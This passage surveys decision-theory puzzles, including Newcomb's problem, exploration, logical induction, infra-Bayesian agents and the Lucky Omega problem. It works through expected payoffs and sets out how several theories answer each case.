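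In Newcomb's problem, Hoang has the predictor use everything the agent knows, and perhaps more, to estimate the probability that she will take one box. It then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box with that probability. Suppose she gives each choice 50 per cent. If the predictor knows nothing more, its estimate is also 50 per cent, so one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. Suppose instead that extra data will move its estimate to 60 or 40 per cent, and that she finds these equally likely. Given that she takes one box, the average estimate is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 per cent, and given that she takes both, it is 48 per cent. One box is then worth $520,000 and both are worth $481,000. One-boxing is better if the data move the estimate by more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. Her decision therefore depends on how much she thinks the predictor knows about her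 that she doesn't know herself.

Giving an action positive probability makes its expected payoff defined, but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent who almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged her circuits. Conditional on going right, she is malfunctioning, and other bad things follow. If this is why she always goes left, her low estimate of the right-hand path isn't based on the path itself. She is in the same position as the agent who took $1 instead of $100 because of what a truthful predictor told her about cosmic rays.

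### Forced exploration and logical induction

The agent could instead gather evidence by epsilon-exploration, which means choosing at random among her possible acts with a small probability, epsilon. This works only if she can't predict when she is about to explore. In the five-and-ten problem, she would sometimes take the $10 at random, find that it pays $10, and learn to prefer it.

Predictors make this method unreliable, because a random act can have different consequences from a habitual one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer may not foresee a single random theft, or may excuse it as a fluke, so stealing looks profitable when she tries it. But she would not get the job if she had a regular policy of stealing.

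An agent who explores by sometimes acting at random can learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she usually takes one box, and the predictor can forecast her habits but not her random acts. When she takes both at random, she gets $1,001,000 and concludes that two-boxing earns her an extra $1,000. She makes it her habit, and the predictor starts leaving the opaque box empty. If she then takes only that box at random, she gets nothing, so she never learns to go back. If the predictor foresees her random acts too, she gets only $1,000 in total whenever she tries two-boxing, and she keeps to one box. Slepnev made the same point in reply to a commenter who proposed a small chance of random behaviour. Such randomness solves Newcomb's problem if the act and the prediction are randomised together, but Slepnev thought this assumption too strong.

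Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which the prices are the probabilities, and traders who bet well gain influence over the prices. An agent who uses it can know her source code and remain unsure of its output, which is what the defence against the gene required.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how the market can keep mispricing an act that the agent never takes. To value an act, the agent uses the prices of bets that are void unless it performs that act. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, and a rich trader bets that taking the $10 would pay nothing. The agent relies on that price and takes the $5, so the bet is void. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bet next time. One attempted fix is exploration, in which the agent sometimes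 acts at random, because the trader then loses money whenever the agent takes the $10.

Neither remedy works against the troll. In Demski's version for exploring agents, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random, since that isn't a good reason to cross. An agent that uses logical induction may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, but once it notices the proof that crossing is bad, it never crosses again. A simple learning agent that doesn't reason about proofs can do better. If it initially expects the bridge to be safe, it crosses and keeps crossing.

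### Infra-Bayesian agents and embedded agents

More recent work builds the link between the agent and her surroundings into her beliefs. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent works with sets of probability distributions and judges each policy by its lowest expected payoff. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the other problems that led people to invent updateless theories.

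For Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent can leave the forecast open but assign an infinite reward to any world where it is wrong. The lowest payoff for each policy then comes from a world where the forecast is right, which gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. She therefore takes one box, and she also takes the Frustrater's envelope. An agent who judged acts by their lowest expected payoff across probability assignments took the envelope too, but she took both of Newcomb's boxes because she held the forecast fixed while comparing acts. The infra-Bayesian agent also need not count her policy as evidence about her genes, because her beliefs specify how the world responds to a policy, and genes don't respond to it. But she still needs a hypothesis about what does respond, which someone has to give her or she has to learn.

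*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements a small version of such an agent for Newcomb-like problems and tasks where an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. According to the paper, CDT and EDT both misdescribe the causal structure of the environment in Newcomb's problem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals directly with acts of probability zero. An agent who considers an act she never performs infers that she is in a different universe from the actual one, and asks how others would respond there. If her prior links her policy to her opponent's, then in the universe where she defects, the opponent may defect too. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is therefore an equilibrium. This resolves the dilemma between two similar agents, and Newcomb's problem has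 the same structure when the predictor copies the agent. But the approach still allows bad counterfactuals. An agent who always takes the $5 could believe she would take the $10 only in a universe where it was worthless.

Other work examines whether an agent would keep her decision theory if she could change it. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents who act on proofs, because it implies that they can't prove that a successor with the same axioms proves only true statements. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory in which agents use probabilities and avoid this obstacle. These results are relevant to Benson-Tilsen's doubt about whether an agent would delete her own chicken rule, but they don't decide any of the predictor cases.

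### Lucky Omega

"If I had chosen differently" can have two readings even when the notion of policy is precise. In the *Lucky Omega Problem*, a programmer submits a program to play a prisoner's dilemma, and Omega draws the opponent at random from an enormous but finite set of programs. Omega truthfully tells the submitted program whether the two are identical, but always tells the drawn program that they are. Only the programmer's payoff matters. Suppose it is as follows:

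| | Drawn program cooperates | Drawn program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted program cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Submitted program defects | 11 | 1 |

The programmer has submitted a general-purpose agent, and the agent hears "yes". Let *q* be the tiny chance that Omega draws this agent's program, and suppose that the agent defects whenever she hears "no". If she cooperates on hearing "yes", she gets 10 when Omega draws her program. If she defects, she gets 1 in that case, because her copy defects too. Cooperating therefore raises her expected payoff by 9*q*.

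But the programmer could have submitted a program that always defects. Omega would still have drawn the cooperative agent with probability *q*, in which case the defecting program would have collected 11. In every other draw, the two submissions do equally well. Always defecting therefore has the higher expected payoff, by *q*.

In the post, an agent who follows FDT cooperates. A CDT agent who is unsure whether she is the submitted program or the drawn one also cooperates, because the drawn program always hears "yes" and a submitted one hardly ever does. An updateless agent does what the best program in her place would do, and defects. This seems to contradict an earlier argument that the last two approaches agree, but according to the post there is probably no real contradiction, and the case just doesn't meet some assumption of that argument. Cooper and colleagues study when CDT can match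 the best policy, and they let parts of the environment depend on the agent's policy. If the drawn program counts as such a part whenever it is a copy of the agent, cooperating is both the best policy and the act CDT favours.

A commenter argues that the dispute is about whether to use the probabilities from before or after hearing "yes", and that only intuition can settle it. The commenter would cooperate, while another reader thinks the agent should obviously defect. The arithmetic suggests that the programmer and the agent also differ in what they hold fixed. The programmer holds fixed the text of the program that Omega draws and changes which program to submit. The agent holds fixed that Omega drew a copy of her and changes what both copies do. The policy formula gives a different answer for each because it doesn't specify whether the state of the world is "Omega drew this text" or "Omega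 drew my program". The agent has some reason to prefer the second description, since she can decide what her program outputs but can't turn herself into the program that the programmer should have sent.
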